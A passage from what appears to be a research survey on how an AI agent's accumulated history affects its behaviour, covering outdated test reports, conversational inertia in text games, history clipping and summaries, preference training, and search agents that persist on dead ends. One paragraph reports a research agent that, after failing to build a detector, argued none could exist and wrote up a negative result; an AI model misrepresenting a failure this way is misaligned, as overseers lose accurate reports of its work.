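The 14-billion-parameter model broke working programs 22 percentage points more often with the outdated report than with the current one (95% confidence interval 9 to 37). The outdated failures do not explain all of this increase. The model also broke 17 programs when given neutral text, perhaps because nothing told it that the tests were passing. The 13-point difference between the outdated report and neutral text was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither were any of the differences for the smaller model.

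In some tasks the outdated report clearly steered the revision. One program encoded text by shifting each letter along the alphabet, by 4 places in the correct version and 12 in the wrong one. After reading the outdated report, the smaller model changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs.

The report came from running the tests, so misleading text can cause this kind of harm even when the model didn't write it. However, Gao and colleagues presented the old failures as facts about the current program. In an ordinary history, the report would appear before the fix, so an agent might recognise that it was out of date.

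Their remedy is to label every report with a fingerprint of the code it describes, so that the harness can reject the report once the code has changed. By design, this would have caught the outdated report in all 46 cases where a program broke. They also tried it in live runs of the smaller model, with an added rule that accepted a revision only if it passed additional tests. The model broke fewer correct programs, down from 13 to 0 out of 135, but it also repaired fewer wrong ones, down from 100 to 93. All 13 broken programs came from three tasks, so the improvement could easily be chance.

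## Agents in text games and web shops copy their earlier replies

In March 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang began streaming an agent that used Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. The model can read more than a million tokens at once. But Google reports in its technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), that when the agent's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls the observation anecdotal and gives no figures.

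The content of the context, as well as its length, may also have contributed. The harness replaced the agent's recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and condensed the older summaries every 1,000 turns, so the model had written much of the record itself. Wrong statements about the game sometimes entered the agent's goals and summaries, which Google calls "context poisoning", and they could take a very long time to remove. For example, the agent spent many hours trying to find tea for a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in later remakes of the game. The idea came from the model's training, and Google attributes fixations like this partly to the goals that the agent set itself.

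The agent still finished the game. The first run took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness, and the second took 406.5 hours with a fixed harness. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent went on to complete two more Pokémon games, one without losing a battle, after people had repeatedly improved the harness. It is unclear how much of this progress came from the harness rather than the model.

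### Attention to matching positions

Text games allow more controlled tests. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute repetition in such games to conversational inertia, in which the model imitates its earlier replies instead of responding to the current state. They looked for signs of it in the model's attention.

An agent's replies in a game tend to be a short thought followed by an action. If the model is copying, each new token should attend heavily to the tokens at about the same place in earlier replies. Wan and colleagues measured this with the attention weights from the model's last layer, averaged over all heads. For each token of a new reply, they added up the weights on tokens within five positions of the same place in each earlier reply (tokens 5 to 15 for the tenth token), then averaged these sums over the whole reply.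 They call the result diagonal attention, because matching positions form a diagonal line on a plot of one reply against another.

Across eight environments, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 9.0% of its attention to its earlier replies, including 2.1% to matching positions in them (diagonal attention). The averages for Llama-3.1-8B were 7.1% and 1.5%. Qwen3-8B also repeated its previous action more often, in 22% of steps in a maze (17% for Llama) and 28% in a crafting game (6% for Llama). These results fit the idea that diagonal attention goes with repetition, but two models are too few to establish it.

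As rounds increased, the share of attention on earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on the user's messages, which contain the observations, stayed about the same. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence of imitation rather than a general effect of length, since every round adds both a reply and an observation. However, a new reply resembles old replies much more than it resembles observations, so the model might attend to any text of that form, whoever wrote it.

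Wan and colleagues say they have not shown that diagonal attention causes the poor performance. Their caution is justified, because researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which very different attention patterns produced identical predictions. An attention pattern can even work against the behaviour it accompanies. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), certain attention heads were more common in models that followed a particular rule, yet blocking their attention pattern could make a model follow the rule more. A stronger test would change the attention directly and check whether behaviour changes as predicted, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026)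 does.

### Two histories for one position in a maze

A test with invented histories gives better evidence that agents imitate their past moves. Wan and colleagues placed an agent at a fixed position in a maze and gave it one of two four-move histories. One led directly to that position (left, left, up, up), and the other went back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent then had 60 moves to reach the goal.

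Agents with the back-and-forth history did much worse than those with the direct route, although the position, the goal and the number of earlier moves were the same, so the content of the history must have mattered. Some of the difference may come from how much of the maze the agents had seen rather than from imitation, since the direct route crosses more squares.

The effect also outlasted the four invented moves. When the harness kept only the last six rounds, those moves soon dropped out of the context, but the agent still reached the goal in only 2 of 64 runs. This makes sense if the agent copied the pattern, because its copies would fill the window and serve as new examples. When the harness periodically removed all but the latest round, the agent reached the goal in 21 of 64 runs.

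The model did not choose the invented moves, and no version of the test presented them as another player's. The results therefore support the idea that the model imitates what the record contains, but they don't show that it would have ignored the same moves if they had been presented as another player's.

### Four ways to manage the history

Wan and colleagues compared four ways to manage an agent's history, where a round is one observation and the model's reply to it:

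- Full history keeps every round.
- A sliding window keeps only the latest rounds, here six.
- Clipping lets the history grow to a limit and then cuts it back sharply. Here the limit is 12 rounds and the cut leaves one.
- The summary method clips in the same way, but first has a model summarise the context. The summaries accumulate and stay in the context.

With clipping from 12 rounds to 1, the harness deletes nothing for the first 11 rounds. After round 12, it deletes rounds 1 to 11, so the model chooses its next action with only round 12 as its history. The history then grows until it reaches 12 rounds again after round 23, when the harness makes the next cut.

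| Rounds completed | In the window of six | After clipping from 12 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| 11 | 6–11 | 1–11 |
| 12 | 7–12 | 12 |
| 13 | 8–13 | 12–13 |
| 22 | 17–22 | 12–22 |
| 23 | 18–23 | 23 |

Once the window is full, both methods give the model six rounds on average, but the window always contains several recent replies to copy, while clipping regularly leaves only one.

Clipping also takes less computation than a window, because the server can reuse its earlier computation between cuts. A window prevents this reuse by changing the start of the history at every step. In speed tests, the model processed its input two to seven times as fast with clipping as with the window.

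### Results in eight environments

The tests covered a maze, the household game ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, the crafting game TextCraft, the grid game FrozenLake, the word game Hangman, and the puzzles 2048 and Rush Hour. The models were Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Wan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which should reduce the repetition that greedy decoding produces. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, where 100 is the maximum:

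| Environment | Full history | Window | Summary | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 39.0 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| ALFWorld | 61.0 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| WebShop | 23.3 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| TextCraft | 67.5 | 71.3 | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| FrozenLake | 63.5 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.5 |
| Hangman | 75.1 | 85.3 | 88.9 | 85.1 |
| 2048 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 70.9 |
| Rush Hour | 40.3 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
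| Average | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |

Full history did worst in every environment, even in those that capped its length. In 2048, for example, a game could last 60 rounds, but the "full" history contained at most 20.

The window and clipping kept histories of the same average length, so average length can't explain the 4-point gap between their scores. The gap is also large compared with the standard errors of the two average scores, which were about 0.6 points. The summary method makes the same cuts as clipping and scored almost the same, so most of its advantage over the window probably comes from the cuts rather than the content of the summaries.

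A window of one round scored 62.2 on average, better than full history but worse than a window of six. A window of 11 scored 60.7. The agent evidently needed some of its recent history but did worse when that history was always long.

These results don't hold everywhere for the other two models. GPT-4o-mini did better in ALFWorld with full history (62.0) than with the window (52.5), clipping (54.5) or summaries (56.2), and it also did best with full history in WebShop. Across the eight environments, it averaged 64.6 with full history, 66.0 with the window and 71.1 with clipping, though much of the gain from clipping came from TextCraft. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.2 with clipping and 58.6 with the window, a difference that could be due to chance, and it did better with the window in four of the eight environments.

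Wan and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B 16 times on each of 50 ALFWorld tasks, with clipping and with the window. The success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points on ten tasks, and clipping had the higher rate on nine of them. Clipping helped when the agent had to remember which places it had already searched, because the history could grow to 11 rounds before a cut. But the longer history could also hurt performance. In one task, an unexpected result led the agent to treat the task as impossible, and it kept writing "exit" until the next cut removed the exchange.

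None of the three models wrote extended reasoning before acting, and all were small or inexpensive. Thinking protected Qwen3 models from their earlier errors in the running sum, so it might also weaken conversational inertia, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Removing only the replies

A window and a clip both delete observations along with the model's replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) changed only the replies. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the later messages in real conversations between people and chatbots. One version kept the whole conversation. The other two kept every user message but replaced each earlier reply, one with a placeholder and the other with a one-sentence summary.

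GPT-5 judged the answers. Models often answered better when they saw one-sentence summaries of their earlier replies instead of the full replies. Their new answers were also about 25% shorter, because models that saw the full replies tended to repeat material from them. Replacing the replies with placeholders lowered quality modestly but kept the answers about as relevant. Deleting the entire conversation, including the user's messages, lowered quality substantially.

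In one conversation, the user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model still had its UMAP code in its context, and it caused a bug by copying a setting that didn't belong in the new program. It wrote the program correctly when the UMAP code was left out.

The replies in the main experiment came from the original conversations, so the models being tested had generally not written them. Huang and colleagues also ran a version that used each model's own replies, and there the models often did as well with placeholders as with full replies. A model's own replies might be less useful to it than another chatbot's, but the harness labelled both as the model's own, so the effect of that label remains untested.

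Chats also need less history than most agent tasks. Huang and colleagues found that the models could answer 36% of the later messages without the earlier conversation. An agent halfway through a household task rarely receives a message it can answer without knowing what came before.

### Training on a long and a short history

Wan and colleagues' method, Context Preference Learning, trains a model to favour actions chosen with a short history over actions chosen with a long one. The long history was the full record, and the short one was about six recent rounds. At each step, the harness carried out the action chosen with the full history and added the result to both records, so the two choices always concerned the same state. This also meant that the short record could still contain repetitive moves that the long history encouraged. They kept a pair of actions only if the two differed and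 the long history had at least 20 more steps than the short one. They collected 1,000 pairs from each environment.

Training then uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation. Write h for the short history, a⁺ for the action chosen with the short history and a⁻ for the action chosen with the long one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a fixed copy from before training. The loss for one pair is

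loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(a⁺ | h) / π₀(a⁺ | h)) − ln(π(a⁻ | h) / π₀(a⁻ | h))])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction compares an action's probability now with its probability before training. The loss falls when a⁺ gains probability relative to a⁻. The setting β, which was 0.01 here, controls how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point, and a small value lets it move further away.

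When training starts, π and π₀ are identical, so the expression in brackets is 0 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a⁺ and halves that of a⁻, the expression becomes 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.386, and the loss falls slightly to 0.686. The method assumes that actions from short histories are better on average, which was true of Qwen3-8B in these environments but not of GPT-4o-mini in ALFWorld.

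Training raised Qwen3-8B's average with every way of managing the history:

| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 59.0 |
| Window | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| Summary | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Clipping | 68.9 | 72.5 |

The trained model with full history still scored below the untrained model with a window, so training didn't remove the need to shorten the history. With clipping, about two thirds of the gain came from WebShop, where the score rose from 44.4 to 54.9, and the maze, where it rose from 83.0 to 91.5. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

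The same training did little for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score went from 59.2 to 59.8 with clipping and from 48.3 to 47.9 with full history. Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama had less to gain because it started with weaker inertia. But Llama scored about 10 points lower with full history than with a window, roughly the same loss as Qwen3-8B, and if inertia caused that loss, there should have been some for the training to correct.

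The training pairs came from the same eight environments as the tests, so Qwen3-8B may partly have learned how to play these games. To make that harder, Wan and colleagues repeated the training but changed only 0.02% of the model's parameters instead of 0.4%. The average with clipping was still 71.0, which makes simple memorisation less likely, although a test in new environments would be more convincing.

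Training also reduced diagonal attention by about 11% with the window or clipping and 14.5% with full history. Diagonal attention fell more than attention to earlier replies in general, which suggests that the model did more than shift its attention away from the whole history. However, diagonal attention was only 2% of total attention, so an 11% drop is about a fifth of a percentage point. It is unclear whether such a small shift could produce the higher scores, and the training could have improved them in other ways.

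The choice of training pairs also affects the score. When Wan and colleagues trained the model to prefer actions chosen with one round of history over actions chosen with six, the average with clipping rose only to 70.3. Training it to prefer actions chosen with six rounds over actions chosen with a much longer history gave the average of 72.5. Both results fit the window tests, where a moderate history worked best.

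### Web research with a clipped history

Clearing the history could do more damage in web research, where a fact from an early page may become important much later. Wan and colleagues tested this on 128 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The agent used Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for such research. Every method continued from the same first 12 steps and answered each question twice.

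| Method | Correct overall | Answered before the step limit | Correct among those early answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 6 | 25.0% | 27.3% | 55.7% |
| Window of 9 | 23.4% | 26.6% | 58.8% |
| Window of 12 | 24.2% | 25.4% | 58.5% |
| Clipping from 12 to 0 | 25.0% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Summary, 12 to 0 | 27.7% | 63.7% | 37.4% |
| Clipping from 12 to 6 | 29.3% | 30.9% | 61.0% |
| Summary, 12 to 6 | 28.1% | 30.8% | 63.3% |

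Clipping to six rounds did best, but its lead over the matching summary method is well within the standard errors of 1.5 to 2 points. Its 5.9-point lead over the window of nine, which has the same average length, is less likely to be due to chance. The best setting kept more history than in the games, where clipping to six rounds instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 62.1. A research agent presumably needs more of its recent findings to decide what to search for next. The comparison didn't include an agent with full history, so it doesn't show whether clearing the history helped.

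Agents that kept only summaries answered early more than twice as often as the others, and most of those answers were wrong. Wan and colleagues examined 15 failures and found that ten of the summaries presented uncertain findings as definite. One contained a claim that a television series matched the question, followed by a note that there was no evidence for one of the required cast members. Seven left out failed searches, which could lead the agent to repeat them. When the context included six original rounds alongside the summary, early answers became as rare and as accurate as with clipping.

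### When accumulated history helps

*TIDE* (2026) compares agents that see their whole history with agents that see only the task and the latest observation. It covers 17 models, including much larger ones and several thinking models, in five environments. In BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), FrozenLake and Sudoku, the latest observation shows the complete state. In ALFWorld and WebShop, it shows only part, such as the contents of one cupboard.

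The score rewards both solving tasks and solving them early. If Pₜ is the share of tasks solved within t turns and T is the number of turns allowed, the score is the area under the curve of Pₜ divided by T:

AUV = (1/T) × Σ (Pₜ + Pₜ₊₁) / 2, summed from t = 0 to T − 1

Suppose an agent has four turns and solves half its tasks on the second turn and the rest on the fourth. The values of P are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the score is (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.375. The memory index is the score with the history minus the score without it, so a positive value means that the history helped. These are the values for five of the models, in points out of 100:

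| Model | FrozenLake | BlocksWorld | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | −21.9 | −11.7 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | −5.5 | 4.7 | −2.4 | 20.6 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.4 | 35.5 | 12.7 | 46.7 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.2 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 63.3 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 62.2 | 26.1 |

History helped all 17 models in ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, almost none of them could solve anything without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 62.9 with its history and 0.7 without.

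In the three games that show their complete state, the index was negative in only 11 of 51 combinations of model and game, although *TIDE* describes harm from history as widespread there. Seven of the 11 were in FrozenLake, and most of those were losses of one or two points on 100 tasks, which could be chance. Phi-4-reasoning is the clear exception. About half of Llama-3.3-70B's BlocksWorld score came from its history, although it could see all the blocks at every step. So history can still help an agent that sees the complete current state, perhaps because the history also contains the agent's plan.

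These results are compatible with the losses Wan and colleagues found in ALFWorld and WebShop, because an agent can do far better with its full history than with none, and better still with only the last six rounds. When *TIDE* varied the number of recent turns the agent could see, most of the benefit came from the five most recent, and scores levelled off beyond that. Qwen3-8B's average in the eight environments instead fell as the window grew from 6 to 11 rounds.

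*TIDE* also measures how often an agent loops, which means returning to an earlier state and immediately repeating the same sequence of actions. In FrozenLake, these repeats made up 63% of Mistral-7B's actions and 32% of Qwen3-4B's, compared with at most 1% for the DeepSeek and Gemini models. Larger models usually looped less, although Qwen3-30B looped slightly more than Qwen3-4B in FrozenLake. Thinking had no consistent effect. For Qwen3-4B, it cut the share of repeats from 37% to 5% in WebShop but raised it from 16% to 29% in BlocksWorld. The paper doesn't compare these rates with and without the history, so some of the repetition may come from preferences the models had before the first move.

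The evidence on whether summaries help is contradictory. *TIDE* had four small models summarise their own progress, which lowered the score in 19 of 20 combinations of model and environment. Llama-3.1-8B's score, for example, fell from 12.8 to 4.4 in ALFWorld and from 13.1 to 7.9 in WebShop. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the same model did better with summaries than with full history, improving from 20.3 to 31.5 in ALFWorld and from 29.1 to 37.6 in WebShop. They wrote a summary only about once every 11 rounds and always kept the latest round word for word, which may explain the difference. Summaries can also make agents repeat tool calls. *DeLoop* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 29.0% with full history to 57.3% with summaries.

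Whether summarizing the history helps also depends on the type of task. *S3Gym* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) gave agents a record of earlier games before they played again. Summaries helped when a few compact rules carried over from one game to the next. In games that required quick reactions to details, the original record was often better.

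## Search agents stay on unproductive paths

An agent stuck in a text game tends to repeat its moves, but a research agent can write a new query at every step and still be stuck, because all its queries follow the same unproductive line. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents whose reviews of their own research projects kept coming back negative, yet neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. They could have handed the problem to a subagent with a clean context, but they rarely did. When one agent's early attempts to build a detector failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and offered no way to give up.

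Two other studies from 2026 tested whether agents stay on unproductive paths because they took the earlier steps themselves. One concluded that they do, while the other found no effect of authorship. The studies changed different things, so their results may be compatible.

### Search results from the model's own query

Deep research agents answer a question through many rounds of web searching. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Inertia to Objectivity* that these agents have an "inertia bias": once an agent has produced a query, plan or provisional conclusion, it judges what follows from it less objectively. Unlike conversational inertia, this bias doesn't require imitation. An agent can show it while doing something new, such as opening a useless page that its query found.

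To measure inertia bias, the researchers built a benchmark called IBIS. Qwen3-max wrote 1,016 factual questions with search queries, and the researchers kept 712 based on ratings by three other models. They ran each query through Google, and three people read the titles and snippets and decided what an agent should do next. IBIS contains only cases where all three people agreed. In 245 cases the results are irrelevant and the agent should search again, and in 209 at least one result looks relevant and the agent should open a page.

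Each model saw every case in two forms. In the agentic form, the conversation includes a message in which the model calls the search tool, followed by the results of that call. In the observer form, the user's message supplies the same results as outside information, with no earlier message from the model. Both forms remind the model to change the query if the results don't help. These are the shares of correct next actions:

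| Model | Should search again: agentic | Should search again: observer | Should open a page: agentic | Should open a page: observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 59% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-max | 26% | 41% | 98% | 97% |

All six models were worse at rejecting irrelevant results when the search appeared to be their own. Zhang and colleagues report a gap of roughly 15 to 30 points, though the gaps for individual models range from 14 to 39.

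The models did better in the agentic form when the right move was to open a page. They were evidently more likely to open a page after a search of their own, whether or not that was correct. With both kinds of case weighted equally, the observer form still raised every model's accuracy by 5 to 15 points.

The researchers also checked whether superficial features of the search results, such as length or overlap with the query, could predict which cases a model answered differently in the two forms. The 18 features they tried did no better than chance. This check doesn't address the difference in message format. After a search call and its results, the usual next step is to open a page, so a model could be continuing a familiar sequence rather than favoring its own query.

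Qwen3-max wrote all the queries, so the other models were tested on queries they hadn't written. Qwen3-max's gap was 15 points, the second smallest, though we might expect it to be unusually large if authorship mattered. One model is too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a query's place in the conversation can be enough to produce the effect.

### Judging pages and answers without the history

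Zhang and colleagues looked for the same problem in complete runs by reading transcripts of an existing research agent with GPT-4.1 on the GAIA questions. They judged that the agent failed to reject irrelevant results in 24% of its searches, and that this led to wrong conclusions in 13.5% of its sub-tasks.

Their system, NIS-Agent, removes the history from two decisions. A manager model plans the work and passes sub-tasks to a worker that searches the web. Before the worker opens a page, a filter reads only the task, the query and the search results. If nothing looks relevant, the filter rewrites the query.

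The other isolated decision comes when the manager first has an answer. One step reorganises the manager's record into a chain of numbered inferences, each linked to its evidence. The next step checks separately whether each inference follows from the one before it. The manager reads any objections with its full history in view and can overrule them.

On IBIS, the filter rejected irrelevant results more often than the same model did in the agentic form. The rejection rate rose from 4% to 72% for GPT-4o and from 66% to 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did even better in the observer form, so the filter is not always the best way to present the results.

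To see what each part contributed to complete tasks, they removed parts of NIS-Agent and ran it with GPT-4o on 165 GAIA questions:

| Version | Score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 61.8% | 102 |
| Without the page filter | 59.4% | 98 |
| Reorganised reasoning, but no check of each link | 58.8% | 97 |
| Without any part of the answer check | 57.0% | 94 |

The filter accounts for four questions and the answer check for eight, and differences this small could be chance. Removing either one also removes an extra review of the agent's work, so these results don't show that isolation caused the gain. A more direct comparison used 50 questions. The worker averaged 9.8 searches with no filter, 8.9 with a filter given the worker's history, and 7.6 with the isolated filter. This favours isolation, although fewer searches don't necessarily produce better answers.

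With the same model, the complete system scored about 7 points higher than the agent it was based on and used 33% fewer tokens per question. Isolation occasionally caused failures. When the answer was a figure deep in a company's annual report, the snippet contained only the title and date, so the filter discarded the page. The researchers found few failures of this kind, partly because the agent could often find the same information elsewhere.

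They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, NIS-8B, to be less prone to the bias. Starting from Qwen3-8B, they used 4,293 examples in which a stronger model had chosen the next action after seeing the results in the observer form. Reinforcement learning followed, on 9,964 prompts that each stopped just after the agent's first search. The reward was

R = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × action

where "action" was 1 for a good choice, 0.7 for the right kind of action with poor details, and 0 for the wrong kind. A new query that merely repeated the old one, for example, would earn 0.7 if searching again was right.

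NIS-8B correctly searched again in 67% of cases in the agentic form and 69% in the observer form, a gap of under 2 points. The paper gives no IBIS scores for Qwen3-8B before training, so we can't tell how much of the small gap came from the training. The training cases followed the same design as IBIS but used different questions. Inside NIS-Agent, NIS-8B answered 105 GAIA questions correctly, three more than GPT-4o.

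### Ten steps along a dead end

In IBIS, the history contains only one search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a history of ten unproductive steps and separated the effect of its content from that of its length. They generated fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents, so that the models couldn't rely on facts from their training.

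One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The correct route runs through four documents. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, which Dagny Hollman led. Hollman later founded an organisation in Harrowgate, and that organisation is Cobalt Laboratories. Another route leads from the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, which has no connection to the answer.

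The agent started with no history, a dead-end history of ten tool calls and results along the wrong route, or a neutral history of ten calls that returned unrelated documents from the same world. The neutral history had the same structure as the dead-end history and was within 5% of its length. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. A run counted as switching strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the right route.

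Write p₀ for the share of runs that switched with no history, pN for the share with the neutral history, and pD for the share with the dead-end history. The total loss of switching splits into two parts:

p₀ − pD = (p₀ − pN) + (pN − pD)

The first bracket is the loss from the history's length, and the second is the further loss from its dead-end content. Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with a neutral history and 23.5% with a dead-end history. The total loss was therefore 76.5 points, with 13 from length and 63.5 from content.

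The other models lost much less:

| Model | Lost to length | Lost to dead-end content | 95% confidence interval for content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 13.0 points | 63.5 points | 55.3 to 70.1 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 17.4 | 12.4 to 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 15.0 | 10.3 to 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 8.0 | 4.4 to 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 5.0 | 2.1 to 9.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 to 1.9 |

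The dead-end content made eight of the nine models switch routes less often, with MiniMax M2.5 the exception. The length of the history reduced switching only in Qwen3-Next. However, ten brief searches are a short history by current standards, so the length of a record with hundreds of steps might still have an effect. The measure is also lenient, because an agent that made eleven calls on the wrong route and one on the right route would count as having switched.

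It is less clear why the dead-end content hindered the agents. The history ended with a user's message asking the agent to continue "from where you left off", which an agent could take as an instruction to stay on the same route. The dead-end results also contained names that the agent could search for next, while the neutral results suggested no particular next search. The agents may have been following leads without being especially reluctant to abandon earlier work.

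### The agent's own work or another assistant's

To test whether authorship mattered, Xiao and Yu rewrote the dead-end steps as notes, one line per step, and put them before the question. One version described the notes as the work "you have done so far" and the other attributed them to a previous assistant. They detected no statistically significant difference in how often any of the ten models switched. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the notes were attributed to a previous assistant, the opposite of what inertia bias would predict.

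This test could hardly have found an effect for several of the newer models. The difference for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.0 points, with an interval of ±1.9 points. The length comparison gave exactly the same interval for these models, and they had switched in every run of it. If they also switched in every run of the authorship test, the notes weren't keeping them on the dead end, so there was no persistence for the stated author to affect.

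Opus 5 switched less often (in 85% of runs) when the same steps appeared as tool calls in its own turns. The notes contained less text than the tool calls and their results, so format may not be the only reason for the difference. But the difference fits with IBIS, where the agentic form, unlike the observer form, puts a tool call in the model's turn. IBIS changes both the message format and the apparent author, while the notes change only the stated author. Both findings could be right if models respond to where earlier work appears in the conversation and largely ignore a sentence about who did it.

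The studies also measured different decisions. IBIS records the next action, while Xiao and Yu's agents had 12 calls in which to change direction, so a brief bias could show up in IBIS but disappear in the longer test.

Evidence from other tasks mostly supports the idea that position in the conversation matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that models rate work more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn, while a plain statement of authorship has little effect. In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), 14 open models received the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of their own reply. They were 64.5% less likely, on average, to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Tsui attributes this to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship, because the position of the error also changed.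 Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference.

One result suggests that labeling an answer as a model's own can make the model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then let it change its answer. It changed 13.1% of its answers when its first choice was shown and 32.5% when that choice was hidden. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, showing it made almost no difference to how often Gemma changed the answer.

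A direct test would present the same dead-end steps both as tool calls and as notes with the same text. It would attribute each version to the agent itself in half the runs and to another agent in the rest. The task would also need to be hard enough that the agents didn't switch every time. Xiao and Yu tried letting agents do the unproductive work themselves, by rigging the first five searches to favour the dead end. Qwen3-Next then switched in 24 of the 25 runs that reached an ordinary search, but the other 175 runs ended before that point, so those 25 may not be typical.

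### Wrong guesses from the user

A user can also start an agent on the wrong path. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user mentioned a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mainly because its searches stopped finding documents that supported the right answer. Opus 5's accuracy did not detectably fall. When agents had to state their own first guess, accuracy did not detectably change in eight of nine models and rose in the other. The agents' guesses differed from the user's and were sometimes right, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who made the guess.

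Telling the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 40 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 23 points for Qwen3-Next. It lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents. *DeepRewind* (2026) instead builds a check into the harness. Before the agent accepts a claim or rejects an alternative, the system estimates how hard that decision would be to reverse. This reduced premature commitments by 59.1%, but the share of expected insights that appeared in the final reports rose by only 3.6 percentage points.

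### Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

People sometimes continue with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, or the sunk-cost fallacy when past spending is the reason. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, people put the most additional money into a failing division when they had chosen that division themselves.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated this experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model first invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, or was told that a predecessor had done so. It then divided another $20 million between them. When the first investment had gone badly, the model gave that division $4.65 million if the choice had been its own and $5.18 million if it had been the predecessor's. The model therefore invested slightly less when it was responsible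 for the first choice, the reverse of Staw's finding.

More elaborate scenarios gave different results. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. But the overall average allocation reported for these runs is inconsistent with the averages for the two groups, so the exact figures may be wrong.

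In another scenario, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. This result doesn't show that past commitment was responsible, because there was no version without these pressures for comparison, and the stock options gave the character a financial reason to favour the division.

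*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found practically no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, under any of twelve versions of a written scenario. Xiao and Yu also label their dead-end experiment "sunk cost", but a dead-end history contains names and queries the model can use in its next search, while the written scenarios tell the model how much someone has spent. This difference could explain why dead-end histories made most models somewhat less likely to change direction, even though the written scenarios did not make gpt-oss-120B persist.

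### Recognising a failed search without acting on it

The inertia bias explanation is that agents stay on unproductive paths because they misjudge the results. A separate group, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), found in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* that agents usually recognise useless results but don't act on that judgement.

Their agents had up to eight actions to answer a question from a small collection of paragraphs. When the search tool failed, it returned paragraphs from other questions. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, only in the copy, whether the result was useful. The copy included the agent's own searches, so inertia bias could have affected the model's answer. Yet the models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. The rate fell to 76% to 97% when the results came from the right pages but lacked the necessary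 facts.

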